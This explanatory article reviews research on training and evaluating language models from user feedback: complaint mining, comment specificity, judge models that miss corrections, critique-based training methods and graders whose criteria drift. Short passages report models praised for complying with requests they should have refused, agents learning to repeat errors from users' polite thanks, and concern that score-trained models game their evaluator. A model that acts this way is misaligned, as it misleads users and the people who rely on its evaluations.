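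### Complaints in old conversations

Liu and colleagues used two public collections of conversations. LMSYS comes from Chatbot Arena, a website where people test anonymous models against each other. WildChat comes from people who used OpenAI's GPT models for free in return for sharing their conversations. They labelled about 100 conversations by hand and found that more than half of the later user messages contained feedback. Most of it was negative: users rephrased their request, said the answer was wrong, explained how to correct it, or asked for something that was missing.

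Praise was rare and sometimes misleading. The requests that led to praise were slightly more toxic than average, because some users praised a model for doing something it should have refused. The researchers therefore focused on complaints.

For each complaint, GPT-4o-mini wrote two new answers, one from the original request alone and one from the request, the old answer and the complaint. A reward model then scored both. The table shows how often the answer that used the complaint scored higher.

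| Source | Reward model saw only the request | Reward model also saw the complaint |
|---|---|---|
| LMSYS | 19% | 48% |
| WildChat | 9% | 44% |

An example explains the first column. Suppose a user asks for a plot and then asks for a label on the y-axis. An answer with the label suits this user better, but a reward model that sees only the first request is unlikely to score it higher.

In the second column, the answers that used the complaint still lost slightly more often than they won, which is harder to explain. One possible reason is that GPT-4o-mini received the old answer only when it also received the complaint. Vicuna-13B, a much weaker model, wrote many of the old answers in LMSYS, and revising a poor draft can give a worse result than starting again.

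Liu and colleagues also trained two small models on 20,000 conversations with rewritten answers. GPT-4 graded the results on MT-Bench, which has 80 short questions, and on 500 of the longer questions in WildBench.

| Model and training data | MT-Bench, without → with complaints | WildBench, without → with complaints |
|---|---|---|
| Vicuna-7B, LMSYS | 6.53 → 6.68 | 28.7 → 24.5 |
| Vicuna-7B, WildChat | 6.38 → 6.86 | 28.0 → 23.4 |
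| Mistral-7B, LMSYS | 5.87 → 5.86 | 49.0 → 41.5 |
| Mistral-7B, WildChat | 5.77 → 6.32 | 51.7 → 31.8 |

When the complaints were used, three of the four MT-Bench scores rose and all four WildBench scores fell. The researchers suggest that users already state clearly what they want in WildBench requests, and that training a model to guess unspoken wishes makes it follow clear instructions less closely. If the customer in Lyon had complained that the reply should be in French, the rewritten answer would be in French. A model trained on that answer and her original English question would learn to answer English questions in French.

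Liu and colleagues also used GPT-4o-mini to find complaints, and its mistakes probably caused some of the noise. When they compared its labels with their own, only 61% of the messages it had marked as feedback were feedback. In a separate breakdown in their appendix, the figure for negative feedback was 30%. Many of the "complaints" in the experiments may have been ordinary follow-up questions.

### From "wrong" to the exact fix

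To avoid this problem, Don-Yehiya and colleagues created errors whose location and remedy they knew. They took 500 difficult requests from Arena-Hard, mostly about software, maths and logic, with answers by OpenAI's o3 model. Google's Gemini 3 Flash then inserted an error into each answer in four different ways, which gave 2,000 faulty answers:

- It swapped cause and effect, so that a rise in interest rates forced up inflation instead of the reverse.
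- It removed a crucial detail.
- It replaced a name or number with a related but wrong one, such as one programming library with another.
- It reversed a piece of logic, so that a program continued only if the user was *not* an administrator.

One of the paper's examples of a missing detail is a database command. The correct version, `DELETE FROM users WHERE status = 'inactive'`, deletes the accounts of inactive users. Without the condition, the command becomes `DELETE FROM users`, which deletes everyone's account but is still valid, so a reader can't tell from its form that anything is missing.

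Gemini also wrote three short comments on each error, in the style of a user typing in a hurry. The first comment said only that something was wrong, the second described the problem, and the third gave the fix. For the database command, they might look like this:

| Comment | What the model still has to work out |
|---|---|
| None | Whether there is an error, where it is and how to fix it |
| "Broken." | Where the error is and how to fix it |
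| "This doesn't limit which accounts get deleted." | Which condition to add |
| "Add WHERE status = 'inactive'." | Only where to put it |

The researchers then asked a larger model (Gemini 3 Flash) and a smaller one (Qwen3-8B) to revise the faulty answers. For each level of detail, the table shows how often each model fixed the error and by what percentage unfixed errors fell compared with no comment.

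| Comment | Larger model | Unfixed errors removed | Smaller model | Unfixed errors removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 86.3% | – | 49.2% | – |
| Something is wrong | 89.7% | 25% | 59.5% | 20% |
| The problem | 92.8% | 47% | 65.9% | 33% |
| The fix | 95.6% | 68% | 80.8% | 62% |

The full fix adds 31.6 percentage points for the smaller model and 9.3 for the larger one, and the researchers say that the smaller model benefits far more. But the smaller model also had far more errors left to fix. As a share of each model's remaining errors, the benefit was slightly greater for the larger model.

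The models differed more in how well they used a description of the problem. Replacing the description with the fix added only 2.8 points for the larger model but 14.9 for the smaller one. So an evaluator who can describe the problem but doesn't know the fix can still give a strong model most of the help it needs, while a weaker model often needs the fix itself.

In the first row, the model received no user comment, but the researchers still told it to look for gaps and inaccuracies and to rewrite the answer. A deployed chatbot would leave the faulty command unchanged if the user said nothing, so the experiment measures only what a comment adds to a request for revision.

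A bare "wrong" did not help with every kind of error. With it, the larger model restored 90.2% of missing details, up from 84.0%, but corrected 79.6% of swapped causes, down from 84.8%. The wording of the comments may explain some of this difference. The sample comments for missing details include "Incomplete.", which indicates the kind of error, while those for swapped causes include "Nope." The 5.2-point fall could also be chance, since it is only about one standard error with about 100 answers per kind of error.

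The paper's figures do not all agree. For the smaller model, the tables give 49.2% without a comment and 80.8% when the comment gives the fix, but the text gives 42.7% and 77.9%. For the larger model, the breakdown by kind of error gives lower averages than the main table: 81.7% without a comment, 84.9% with "wrong" and 90.9% when the comment describes the problem. In every version, more detailed comments led to more fixes on average, so the order is more reliable than the size of the gains.

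Gemini 3.1 Pro judged whether each revision had fixed the error, and the researchers always gave it the correct fix. Its verdicts agreed well with human checks of 94 examples (κ = 0.81). People also checked a sample of the faulty answers and confirmed that 92.2% were wrong. The figure for creative writing was only 59.4%, so the researchers excluded that category from the main results.

The comments are less realistic than the errors. Gemini had inserted each error itself, so each of its comments was about exactly one real fault. In *Different Feedback, Different Updates*, Li, Pan and colleagues (2026) used a language model to check whether first comments from real and simulated users were relevant, specific, actionable and helpful in diagnosing the problem. A comment met all four conditions in 97.0% of tasks with simulated users and 50.4% of tasks with real users.

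### Specific and general advice in 2023

Researchers had compared specific and general comments before, but a model wrote those comments about its own work. In *Self-Refine*, Madaan, Tandon and colleagues (2023) had models criticise their own output and then revise it, up to four times. They asked for comments that were specific (identifying the phrases to change) and actionable (naming a step likely to help). An example is "Avoid repeated calculations in the for loop", as opposed to the more general "Improve the efficiency of the code".

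| Task | Specific comments | General comments | No comments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Making programs faster | 27.5 | 26.0 | 24.8 |
| Rewriting a review to reverse its sentiment | 43.2 | 31.2 | 0 |
| Inventing acronyms | 56.4 | 54.0 | 48.0 |

Specific comments were best in all three tasks, but their lead over general ones ranged from 1.5 to 12 points. The models were GPT-3.5 and an early version of ChatGPT, which are far weaker than those in the 2026 experiment.

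A model's comments on its own work can't add facts the model lacks, and they often miss its mistakes. When ChatGPT reviewed its answers to maths problems, it responded that everything looked good in 94% of cases, and revising the answers raised its score only from 74.8% to 75.0%. When an outside source told the models whether an answer was wrong, the gains exceeded 5 points. This feedback was no more detailed than the one-word "wrong" in the 2026 experiment, but it gave the models information they didn't have.

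### Real comments, after a filter

Don-Yehiya and colleagues repeated their comparison using 1,000 real comments from ShareLM, a collection of public conversations with chatbots. The larger model's revisions resolved the user's complaint 70% of the time without the comment and 89% with it. For the smaller model, the figures were 26% and 53%.

These results are weaker evidence than those for inserted errors. The judge model checked whether the revision did what the comment asked, which favored models given the comment, even when the user was mistaken. Some users wrote only that an answer was wrong, so the judge had no basis for deciding whether the new answer was right. Human checks of 63 examples agreed poorly with the judge's ratings (κ = 0.24).

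The researchers had also used Gemini 3 Flash to judge whether each comment would improve the answer for anyone who asked the same question. They kept comments about factual errors, faulty logic, safety problems and missing crucial information. They discarded matters of taste, such as a request for a shorter answer, and comments that depended on the user's own situation. If someone asks for a pasta recipe and then says it should be vegan, the comment is clear and useful to that person, but it doesn't mean that every pasta recipe should be vegan.

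The filter passed only 47.9% of the comments. Reviewers agreed with 86.1% of the 165 decisions they checked, so it mostly worked as intended. But the comments it removed included most of what a personal assistant would need to know about users. It could also remove corrections that apply to a whole group. If the customer in Lyon had not mentioned France in her first question, the filter might have classified "it's 14 days in France" as a fact about her alone, although it matters to many of the shop's customers.

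Liu and colleagues used no such filter, so their data would have included requests like the vegan one. This difference explains part of the dispute. Don-Yehiya and colleagues show that models can use comments selected because they apply to everyone, while Liu and colleagues show what can happen when a developer trains on unselected complaints.

### A judge that misses the correction

Don-Yehiya and colleagues' main argument is about evaluation. They showed Gemini 3.1 Pro a conversation and two revisions of the answer, one made with the user's comment and one without, and asked which revision was better. The instructions did not include the comment. The last column covers only the pairs in which the revision made with the comment solved the problem and the other did not.

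| Answers | Revision with comment won | Revision without comment won | Tie | Judge chose the only revision that solved the problem |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inserted errors, larger model | 27.2% | 37.8% | 35.0% | 54.6% of 205 |
| Inserted errors, smaller model | 51.2% | 34.3% | 14.5% | 80.8% of 574 |
| Real chats, larger model | 32.5% | 55.4% | 12.1% | 34.0% of 215 |
| Real chats, smaller model | 35.0% | 51.8% | 13.2% | 54.0% of 274 |

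In three of the four rows, the judge more often preferred the revision made without the comment, even though that revision solved the problem less often. A developer relying on these verdicts would conclude that comments make answers worse.

The judge's mistakes in the last column explain only part of the first row. In just 205 of the 2,000 pairs, exactly one of the two revisions fixed the error. If the judge had chosen correctly in all 205, the revisions with comments would still have trailed slightly, winning 31.9% of all pairs against 33.8% for those without. In most of the other pairs, both revisions fixed the error, and the judge may have had good reasons to prefer the one without the comment. For the larger model in real chats, the same correction would reverse the result, with the revisions with comments winning 46.7% of pairs against 41.9%.

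Models could usually detect the inserted errors when nothing else differed. The original answer beat the faulty one at least 96.6% of the time for every kind of error. Two full revisions differ in many ways, and polish may outweigh a small correction. The researchers found that comments led to more content changes, while revisions without comments changed style more often.

They then tried to give the larger model's answers both advantages. When a revision made without a comment had failed to fix the error, they had the model revise it again, both with and without the comment. The judge preferred the second revision made without the comment by 57.3% to 28.9%. In the 123 cases where only the version made with the comment fixed the error, the judge chose that version just 34.2% of the time.

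The judge may also miss the same errors as the model it evaluates. To test this, the researchers had Gemini 3 Flash judge pairs of the smaller model's revisions in which only one was correct. Gemini chose correctly 87.7% of the time when it had been able to fix the error without help, and 72.2% when it had needed the user's comment. A model is therefore a poor judge of whether someone else has fixed an error that it can't find by itself.

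The problem varies by model. In a smaller test with OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B, comments raised the share of errors fixed only from 48.5% to 54.7%, and when only one answer was corrected, the judge chose it 95.2% of the time. This fits the idea that the judge does better when it is much stronger than the model that wrote the answers.

Missing information may also explain some of the judge's apparent mistakes in real chats. The judge wasn't shown the comment saying what the user wanted, so its verdicts may have been reasonable for the original request. When Liu and colleagues included the complaints in their reward model's input, it far more often chose the answers that used them. Repeating the 2026 comparison with the comment in the judge's instructions would show how much of the problem comes from missing information and how much from a preference for polish.

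### Training on what users type

Don-Yehiya and colleagues tested only revision. They expect their findings to hold for training too, but training is harder because the model must apply the lesson to future users who have not made the comment.

*The Era of Real-World Human Interaction* (2025) describes a system in which a model revises an unsatisfactory answer based on the user's next message. The model is instructed not to make the answer much longer unless the user asks for that, and to stay within safety guidelines even if the user suggests otherwise. The system also infers up to five preferences from a user's earlier messages, so a wish for vegan recipes could affect that user's answers without changing everyone else's.

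Another method needs no rewritten answer. *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions* (2026) has the model reassess its own answer after reading the user's next message. In essence, the training signal for each word is

log p(word | request, next message) − log p(word | request).

If the customer's correction lowers the probability of "7" from 0.8 to 0.1, the signal for that word is ln(0.1/0.8) = −2.08. The friendly greeting is as likely as before, so its signal is close to zero and training barely changes it. When the next message has nothing to do with the answer, such as a request to multiply 27 by 4, the signal is close to zero for every word. This gives some protection when ordinary follow-up questions are misclassified as complaints. It doesn't protect against a user who is confidently wrong if her correction shifts the model's probabilities.

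Li and colleagues divide each comment into parts before training. They label a part "Fix" if every valid answer to the original request must satisfy it, "Spec" if only some valid answers do, and "Null" if it gives no reliable direction for improvement. If the customer writes, "It's 14 days in the EU. A one-line answer would do. Do you sell scarves?", the refund period is a Fix, the request for a one-line answer is a Spec, and the question about scarves is Null.

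One of their models classified 19.4% of the parts in real conversations as Fix, 42.9% as Spec and 37.7% as Null. The system trains the model's default behaviour only on the Fixes. A second component learns from the Specs when to suggest an optional change to a finished answer.

Discarding the Specs lowered the larger model's score on IFEval, a test of following precise instructions, from 69.7% to 67.3%. Training the default behaviour on both Fixes and Specs gave 67.6%. The differences are small, but results on two other tests followed the same pattern. They suggest that models perform slightly worse when developers either discard personal requests or apply them to everyone. The division into Fixes and Specs is less certain, since the model being trained classifies the parts.

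Users also leave much of their dissatisfaction out of their messages. In *ThoughtTrace* (Jin, Li and colleagues, 2026), 1,058 people chatted with 20 models and privately noted what they thought of the answers. A judge model rated how well people's next messages covered their private reactions, on a scale from 1 (no overlap) to 5 (full coverage), and the average was 2.00. The notes revealed 1,000 cases of dissatisfaction, compared with 450 in the messages from the same conversations.

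Jin and colleagues trained a small model, Qwen3.5-4B, on answers revised according to either the messages or the notes. Its win rate on Arena-Hard, adjusted for style, was 22.5% before training, 43.6% after training on the message-based revisions and 48.1% after training on the note-based ones. The notes contained more detail, but they also pointed to more than twice as many answers to revise, so quantity may explain some of the extra 4.5 points. People who know they must record their thoughts may also judge answers more sharply than usual.

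An agent can end up being trained on a failed attempt because the user was polite about it. In *Learning through Discernment*, Kongsilp (2026) simulated small agents that worked by day and trained each night on the attempts that seemed to have pleased their users. A separate model judged this from the users' reactions. In an online-shopping test, one version of this model mistook polite remarks from users who had given up for approval, and three of the five agents that relied on it collapsed after the first night's training.

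A later version first checked whether the user had given a clear verdict. It kept four of five agents close to the best possible result for two weeks, but they later declined because clear verdicts were scarce. Across 97 two-week runs, agents that had learned from a larger share of failures ended with lower scores (rank correlation −0.81).

In a customer-service test, reading reactions correctly was not enough, because the simulated customers could not see whether the agent had completed their request. 80% of the lessons came from failures for which the customer had thanked the agent. Similarly, if the customer in Lyon doesn't know that EU customers have 14 days, she may thank the agent for telling her she has 7, and the agent would learn to repeat the error.

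## Training on written critiques without reducing them to a score

*Language Models Can Learn from Verbal Feedback Without Scalar Rewards* (Luo, Liu and colleagues, 2025) gives an example of two critiques that software might convert to the same reward, 0.8: "The response is redundant but correct" and "The response is compact but has many typos." The first response needs cutting and the second needs proofreading, but training on the reward alone would treat them alike.

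Separate scores for correctness and length, like those in HelpSteer2, would distinguish these answers, so the example shows a problem with using a single number more than with using numbers in general. But a developer has to choose in advance what to score, while a reviewer can write about anything. Luo and colleagues add that remarks such as "I'm not sure, maybe try again?" have no obvious score, and that good feedback is easier to get on simple maths problems than on hard programming tasks, which can bias a model trained on both. They therefore train directly on the text.

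### From critique to answer

Their method, the feedback-conditional policy, trains a language model to write answers that would earn a given critique. ("Policy" is the term in reinforcement learning for a model that chooses what to do.) The starting model first answers many requests, and a reviewer comments on each answer. This gives triples of a request, an answer and a critique. Two triples from the shop might be:

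| Request | Answer | Critique |
|---|---|---|
| How long do I have to return a coat in France? | A warm reply that says 7 days | "Friendly but inaccurate" |
| How long do I have to return a coat in France? | A curt reply that says 14 days | "Accurate but cold" |

Software puts the critique in front of the request, between two markers, and trains the model to produce the answer. Training maximises the average of

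log p_new(answer | request, critique).

Bad answers can stay in the training data, because each one still shows the model what kind of answer earns its critique. When someone uses the model, they put the critique they want the answer to earn in front of their request. The shop would write "Friendly and accurate".

Neither triple contains such an answer. Luo and colleagues expect the model to combine what it has learned from mixed critiques, much as an image generator trained on pictures of bananas and of surfers can draw a surfing banana. Their main results don't test this directly, because the researchers drew the desired critiques from those that other answers had already received.

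With enough data, training approaches

p_new(answer | request, critique) ∝ p_start(answer | request) × p_review(critique | request, answer),

where p_review is the probability that a reviewer would write that critique about that answer. Suppose the shop's starting model gives the right refund period 20% of the time. Reviewers write "accurate" about 90% of the right replies and, because some of them don't know the policy, about 10% of the wrong ones. If the shop asks the trained model for an "accurate" reply, it gives the right period with probability

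0.2 × 0.9/(0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.1) = 69%.

Luo and colleagues prove that reward training would reach the same optimum if the reward were log p_review(desired critique) and β, the strength of the KL penalty, were 1. In theory, then, choosing a desired critique still implies a single-number reward. In practice, nobody has to calculate that number, and one model can respond to many different critiques.

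In the second, online stage, the model trains on its own new answers. Software draws a positive critique from the pool, the model writes answers meant to earn it, and the reviewer comments on each one. The model then trains on each answer paired with the critique it received. If an answer was meant to earn "accurate" but the reviewer wrote "friendly but inaccurate", it becomes another example of "friendly but inaccurate". In the ideal case, each round multiplies the odds of the right refund period by 0.9/0.1 = 9, so one round would raise the probability from 69% to 95%.

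### Against training on scores

Luo and colleagues tested the method on Qwen2.5-7B, a small model without prior instruction training. OpenAI's GPT-5-nano wrote all the critiques and scored each answer from 0 to 10. The researchers compared their method with rejection-sampling fine-tuning (RFT), which trains only on correct answers, and GRPO, which has the model write several answers to each problem and reinforces those that score above the group's average. GPT-5-nano provided the scores for GRPO.

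| Training | Maths, average of five tests | General reasoning, average of three tests |
|---|---|---|
| None | 27.0% | 38.7% |
| RFT | 30.4% | 44.6% |
| Critiques, first stage only | 28.8% | 43.5% |
| GRPO | 38.4% | 43.9% |
| RFT, then GRPO | 37.1% | 47.5% |
| Critiques, both stages | 38.7% | 47.8% |

After both stages, training on critiques scored 0.3 points higher than the best score-based method on each set of tests, which is too little to mean much. Using larger batches of problems in the online stage raised its maths average from 35.3% to 38.7%, a far bigger change. The results suggest that, on these tasks, a model can learn as well from text as from scores, but they don't show that text is better.

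The critiques were also much less specific than the argument for written feedback would suggest. GPT-5-nano was instructed to keep its summaries to three sentences, describe answers using only adjectives and adverbs, and not mention where an answer went wrong. "The refund period is wrong for EU customers" would have broken these rules. General descriptions may suit the method, because the same desired critique is placed before every new request and has to make sense each time. It is unknown whether the method could make good use of more specific notes, which helped models most in the revision experiments with typed corrections.

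The experiment still used scores and correct answers. The researchers used GPT-5-nano's scores to select the pool of positive critiques. For the first stage, they kept only problems that the model had sometimes solved and sometimes failed, and chose one right and one wrong answer to each. GPT-5-nano could also see the correct final answer when writing critiques.

The trained model's answers changed with the critique requested. It solved 68.5% of the maths problems in MATH500 when asked for an accurate and clear answer, and 17.1% when asked for an incoherent one. When the requested critique mentioned superfluous code, 74.3% of answers contained code, up from 22.7%. The ordinary instruction-trained version of Qwen2.5-7B solved about 77% of the maths problems whatever critique its prompt contained.

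The direction of training matters too. An older method, critique fine-tuning, trains a model to write the critique when given the answer. With the same short critiques, it lowered the maths average from 27.0% to 9.1%, probably because a model learns little about solving problems from writing a few adjectives.

### Rewards for single phrases

*Text2Grad* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) keeps numerical rewards but attaches them to the phrases a critique concerns. GPT-4o first reasons about an answer, writes a one-paragraph critique, and quotes the phrases that are good or poor according to the critique. A reward model built on Llama 3.1 8B learns to do the same for new answers. Software finds each quotation in the answer and gives every token (a word or part of a word) in a good phrase a reward of +1, every token in a poor phrase −1, and all others 0. PPO then trains the language model on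 these rewards.

If the critique objects to "7" in the shop's reply, that token gets a reward of −1. PPO also gives each token a share of later rewards, which shrinks with distance. Suppose the share shrinks by 5% per token, "7" comes 20 tokens before the end, and we ignore PPO's correction for expected reward. With a single reward of −1 at the end, the last token gets the full −1 and "7" gets −0.95²⁰ ≈ −0.36. With the reward on the phrase, "7" gets −1 and the tokens after it get nothing, but earlier tokens are still penalized, with the one just before "7" getting −0.95.

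The paper describes feedback as nearly three times as effective early in an answer, because the ratio of these penalties is 1/0.36 = 2.8. But the ratio only means that early feedback gets a larger weight, which helps only if it falls on the right word.

This conversion records where a fault is but not how to fix it. The critiques "It should be 14" and "It should be 30" both become −1 on "7". Omissions are even harder to represent, because a missing fact has no tokens to penalise. In one of the paper's examples, the critique says a summary left out someone's fear that a manuscript might be rejected. GPT-4o marked "first time author" and "finding a good editor" as the poor phrases, but neither is the fault the critique names.

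The table compares Text2Grad with PPO using a single reward, and with a version of Text2Grad in which GPT-4o marked phrases without first reasoning and writing a critique. ROUGE-L measures how closely a summary's wording matches that of a human-written summary.

| Test | PPO, single reward | Phrases marked without reasoning | Full Text2Grad |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries, ROUGE-L | 0.262 | 0.275 | 0.291 |
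| Programming problems solved, average of four tests | 62.5% | 59.2% | 66.1% |
| AlpacaEval 2 | 32.4 | 28.6 | 34.7 |
| MT-Bench | 7.43 | 7.49 | 7.58 |

The full method did best on every test. (The paper's text gives the lead over PPO on ROUGE-L as 6.7 points, but its results table shows 2.9.) Without the reasoning, the programming score fell below PPO's and below the model's 61.1% before training. Putting rewards on badly chosen phrases can therefore be worse than using one score for the whole answer.

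Marking more words didn't help either. When GPT-4o labelled about 70% of the tokens in each summary instead of about 30%, ROUGE-L dropped to 0.196. Wang and colleagues found that many of the extra labels fell on verbs and function words, which added noise.

The reward model reproduced GPT-4o's criticism much better for programs than for general questions. For programs, it marked as poor 71% of the tokens that GPT-4o had criticised, and 84% of the tokens it marked were ones GPT-4o had criticised. For general questions, the figures were 22% and 46%, so most of GPT-4o's criticism of those answers never reached the language model.

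### Revising failed answers

*Advancing LLM Reasoning with Natural Language and Numerical Feedback* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses critiques where scores give a model nothing to learn from. In its version of GRPO, a correct answer gets a reward of 1 and a wrong one 0, and training reinforces each answer according to its reward minus the group's average. If the model writes four answers and all are wrong, the average is 0, so each answer's reward minus the average is also 0. After GRPO training, Qwen2.5-7B still failed all four attempts at 29% of its training problems.

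When every first answer to a problem is wrong, Critique-GRPO has the model read a critique of each answer and write a revision. Software checks the revisions and adds some of them to the group of answers, choosing correct ones first. If a correct answer scores 1 and a wrong one 0, adding one correct revision to four wrong answers raises the average from 0 to 0.2, so the revision gets +0.8 and each wrong answer gets −0.2.

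The model then learns to produce the revision from the original problem, without seeing the critique. It should therefore learn to solve the problem without feedback, unlike HelpSteer3's editing model, which needs feedback every time it improves an answer. A further step, policy shaping, gives more weight to tokens in the revision to which the model had assigned low probability.

The researchers first tried three kinds of critique on the problems that the GRPO-trained model kept failing. When told only that its solution was incorrect, the model corrected 7.1% of them. Adding the right final answer didn't help (6.9%), but a step-by-step critique written by another model raised the figure to 55.4%. The final answer evidently gives too little information about which step of a long calculation went wrong.

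They then trained models with each kind. The table gives average accuracy on eight maths, science and general tests, and the average without one of them, AMC 2023, which had an outsized effect.

| Feedback during training | Qwen2.5-7B, all tests | Without AMC 2023 | Qwen3-8B, all tests | Without AMC 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right/wrong reward only | 42.7 | 43.0 | 64.5 | 61.9 |
| Reward and "incorrect" | 44.6 | 43.1 | 66.0 | 63.3 |
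| Reward, "incorrect" and the right final answer | 45.3 | 42.8 | 66.3 | 63.3 |
| Reward and step-by-step critique | 47.1 | 44.9 | 68.3 | 64.8 |

The word "incorrect" gives no more information than a reward of 0, so the gains in the second row must come from the additional attempts and how training uses them. The step-by-step critiques added another 2.5 points for the smaller model and 2.2 for the larger one.

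On AMC 2023, a maths contest where each question is worth 2.5 points, the smaller model's score rose from 40.0 to 62.5, or nine more correct answers. Without this test, its overall gain shrinks from 4.4 points to 1.8, all of which comes from the step-by-step critiques. The larger model keeps more of its gain, at 2.9 points.

Zhang and colleagues also added the parts of their method to the smaller model's training one by one. Training on one randomly chosen revision raised the average by 0.6 points, choosing better revisions added 0.7, and policy shaping added 3.1. Shaping works only on revisions, so part of its gain is due to the critiques.

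Knowledge passed on by a stronger critic can't fully explain the improvement, because Qwen3-8B reached 68.1 by learning from its own critiques of its answers. In *Self-Refine*, ChatGPT's reviews of its own maths barely helped, but Qwen3-8B's training used a check against the right answer to determine when the model revised and which revisions to reinforce.

### How much of the critique is left

*The Rise of Verbal Reinforcement Learning* (Tayal, Sharma and colleagues, 2026), a survey, orders training methods by how much they compress a critique, from least to most.

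| Kind of method | What remains of the critique |
|---|---|
| Feedback-conditioned modelling | The full text |
| Self-improvement | A decision to keep or discard an answer for training |
| Process supervision | A score for each step of the reasoning |
| Preference shaping | A single value that says which of two answers is better |

The survey puts the method of Luo and colleagues in the first group, which it describes as learning from a request, a critique and a revised answer. However, their method does not need a revised answer, so it can use comments that nobody has acted on.

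Text2Grad is closest to process supervision, applied to phrases instead of steps. Critique-GRPO is harder to classify because the model uses the whole critique to revise its answer, but the weight update uses only the revision and the right/wrong reward.

The order is also only approximate. A decision to keep or discard an answer carries at most one bit, which is less than a separate score for each of ten steps. Tayal and colleagues write that models can now produce preference judgements on a scale that increasingly justifies the loss of explanation, and they don't claim that less compression is always better.

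### Averages, optimisation and wrong critiques

Notes such as "too long", "about right" and "too short" can't be averaged the way scores of 2, 3 and 4 can. The feedback-conditional policy avoids this problem by training on each note separately. Disagreement between reviewers then enters through p_review. If the shop asks for a reply that is "about right", the model favours replies that a randomly chosen reviewer would probably describe that way. This is still a kind of average, so a minority's taste counts for little unless the desired critique specifies it.

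Errors that reviewers share also persist when text replaces scores. Suppose reviewers write "accurate" about 60% of warm replies that wrongly say 7 days but only 50% of curt ones that correctly say 14. Each ideal online round then multiplies the odds of the right period by 0.5/0.6. A model that starts by giving each reply half the time would give the right one 14% of the time after ten rounds.

Luo and colleagues saw this kind of feedback loop with length. When some of the desired critiques called for concise answers, the model's answers kept getting shorter and training became unstable. Short answers were apparently praised as concise, which taught the model to write even shorter ones. After the researchers removed critiques about length from the pool, answers grew steadily longer.

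They nevertheless argue that text makes a model less likely to game its evaluator. Late in training, GPT-5-nano scored their model's answers lower than the GRPO model's, although the two models were about equally accurate. But GPT-5-nano also scored clarity, completeness and reasoning, so the GRPO model's answers may have been better in those respects.

Tayal and colleagues warn that a model that follows critiques closely will also follow wrong ones. Critique-GRPO has some protection because a bad critique usually leads to a wrong revision, which earns no reward. This protection matters because only 60% of the step-by-step critiques in the test on failed problems counted as valid. But it requires a reliable way to check answers, and for many of the shop's replies, the reviewer's note is the only check.

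Text2Grad has no separate check of this kind. If its reward model wrongly criticises "14 days", PPO makes the correct refund period less likely. A wrong overall score would also do damage, but it wouldn't single out the phrase the customer most needs.

### Critiques written by models

Almost all the feedback in these experiments came from models. GPT-5-nano wrote every critique for Luo and colleagues, and GPT-4o wrote the main annotations for Text2Grad. Critique-GRPO used critiques from several models, along with template sentences that software filled in after checking the answer.

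The exception is a small test of Text2Grad on summaries, which used human feedback. It reached a ROUGE-L of 0.286, compared with 0.291 using feedback from GPT-4o and 0.262 for PPO. This is encouraging, but the test covered only one task and used feedback that researchers had collected for training, so it doesn't show how the method would handle comments typed by hurried customers.

A model can learn from vague and chatty comments. Luo and colleagues had GPT-5-nano imitate ordinary users by writing first-person remarks, such as "I'm not completely sure about the logic", without mentioning any formula or technical term. Training on these remarks raised the maths average from 27.0% to 32.8%, compared with 35.3% for reviewer-style critiques in the same setting.

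The simulated feedback lacked much of what makes human notes untidy. The simulated user had seen the right answer, commented on every response, and discussed only that response. A real customer may complain about the delivery instead, or write nothing. Luo and colleagues require only that feedback not be deceptive, which doesn't rule out honest mistakes, such as a customer thanking the shop's agent for an answer that gives the wrong refund period.

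People would also struggle to write enough critiques. Each step of the online stage used 2,048 problems with four answers each, so it needed 8,192 new critiques. The model reached its best accuracy within about 30 steps, or roughly 246,000 critiques. At one minute per critique, reviewers would need about 4,100 hours, and they would have to finish each batch before the next step could begin. A developer using human notes this way would probably have to train a model to imitate the reviewers, which would add another conversion between what the reviewers meant and what the language model learns.

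## Evaluators who change their criteria while grading

A developer who can't have people judge every output may ask them to grade a sample, then build automatic checks that match their grades. The checks will be unreliable if a grader's standard changed partway through the sample. Shankar, Zamfirescu-Pereira and colleagues (2024) built EvalGen, a tool for making such checks, and observed these changes in people using it. In *Who Validates the Validators?*, they called the problem "criteria drift".

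### How EvalGen builds a check

EvalGen works on the outputs of a single prompt. GPT-4 reads the prompt and suggests criteria, such as a limit on length, and the user can edit, delete or add criteria. GPT-4 writes several checks for each criterion. Each check is either a short Python program or a prompt for a judge model, and it passes or fails each output. While GPT-4 writes the checks, the user grades outputs with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. For each criterion, EvalGen keeps the check that best matches the user's grades.

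To measure fit, EvalGen uses coverage (c), the share of bad outputs that a check fails, and the false failure rate (f), the share of good outputs that it also fails. The paper's results correspond to the formula

alignment = 2 × c × (1 − f)/(c + 1 − f).

In a test on 100 product descriptions, EvalGen used 16 grades to choose four checks. Together, the checks caught 73% of the bad descriptions but also failed 39% of the good ones, for an alignment score of 0.66. SPADE, an earlier tool that didn't let people influence the criteria, chose nine checks, which caught 49% of the bad descriptions and also failed 39% of the good ones. On 84 summaries of medical calls, both tools had an alignment score of 0.48, but EvalGen used three checks and SPADE used five.

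A thumb judges the whole output, while each check covers one criterion, so EvalGen assumes that an output with a thumbs-up meets every criterion.

### Nine people and a hundred tweets

Shankar and colleagues recruited nine practitioners who had built software with language models for the user study. Each had up to 40 minutes to make checks for a prompt that asked GPT-3.5-Turbo to extract up to three well-known entities from a tweet. Most started from criteria that GPT-4 suggested, and two graded some outputs first.

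Five of the nine participants wanted to add criteria when they saw a new kind of bad output. They also reinterpreted existing ones. Two of them had required every extracted entity to be a proper noun, but after seeing more outputs they wanted to require this only of most entities. Another participant, deciding whether "Nike" was acceptable when the tweet said "#Nike", said, "I think it's hard to know until you see it."

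One participant twice gave a bad grade to an output they did not think was bad, to stay consistent with their earlier grades. Someone checking those grades for consistency would have found nothing wrong. When asked whether the finished checks matched their grades, participants answered 3.8 out of 7 on average, with answers from 1 to 6.

The study was small and nearly everyone worked on the same task. Shankar and colleagues argue that more time would not have settled the criteria, because people were adapting them to the outputs they saw, but they did not test this with longer sessions. *Who's Keeping Score?* (Chopra, Shankar and colleagues, 2026) reports similar behaviour among 12 practitioners who scored patients, essays, products or job applicants. Participants discovered criteria as they read, and one wondered whether the list would ever be complete. The two studies share several authors,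 so the later one is not an independent replication.

People can reinterpret criteria even when they have them in writing. In *Plausibility as Failure* (2025), evaluators of chatbot answers confused the criteria and changed how they applied them from one round to the next. In the second round they paid more attention to references, but tended to judge credibility by the number of sources.

### Ten grades under two standards

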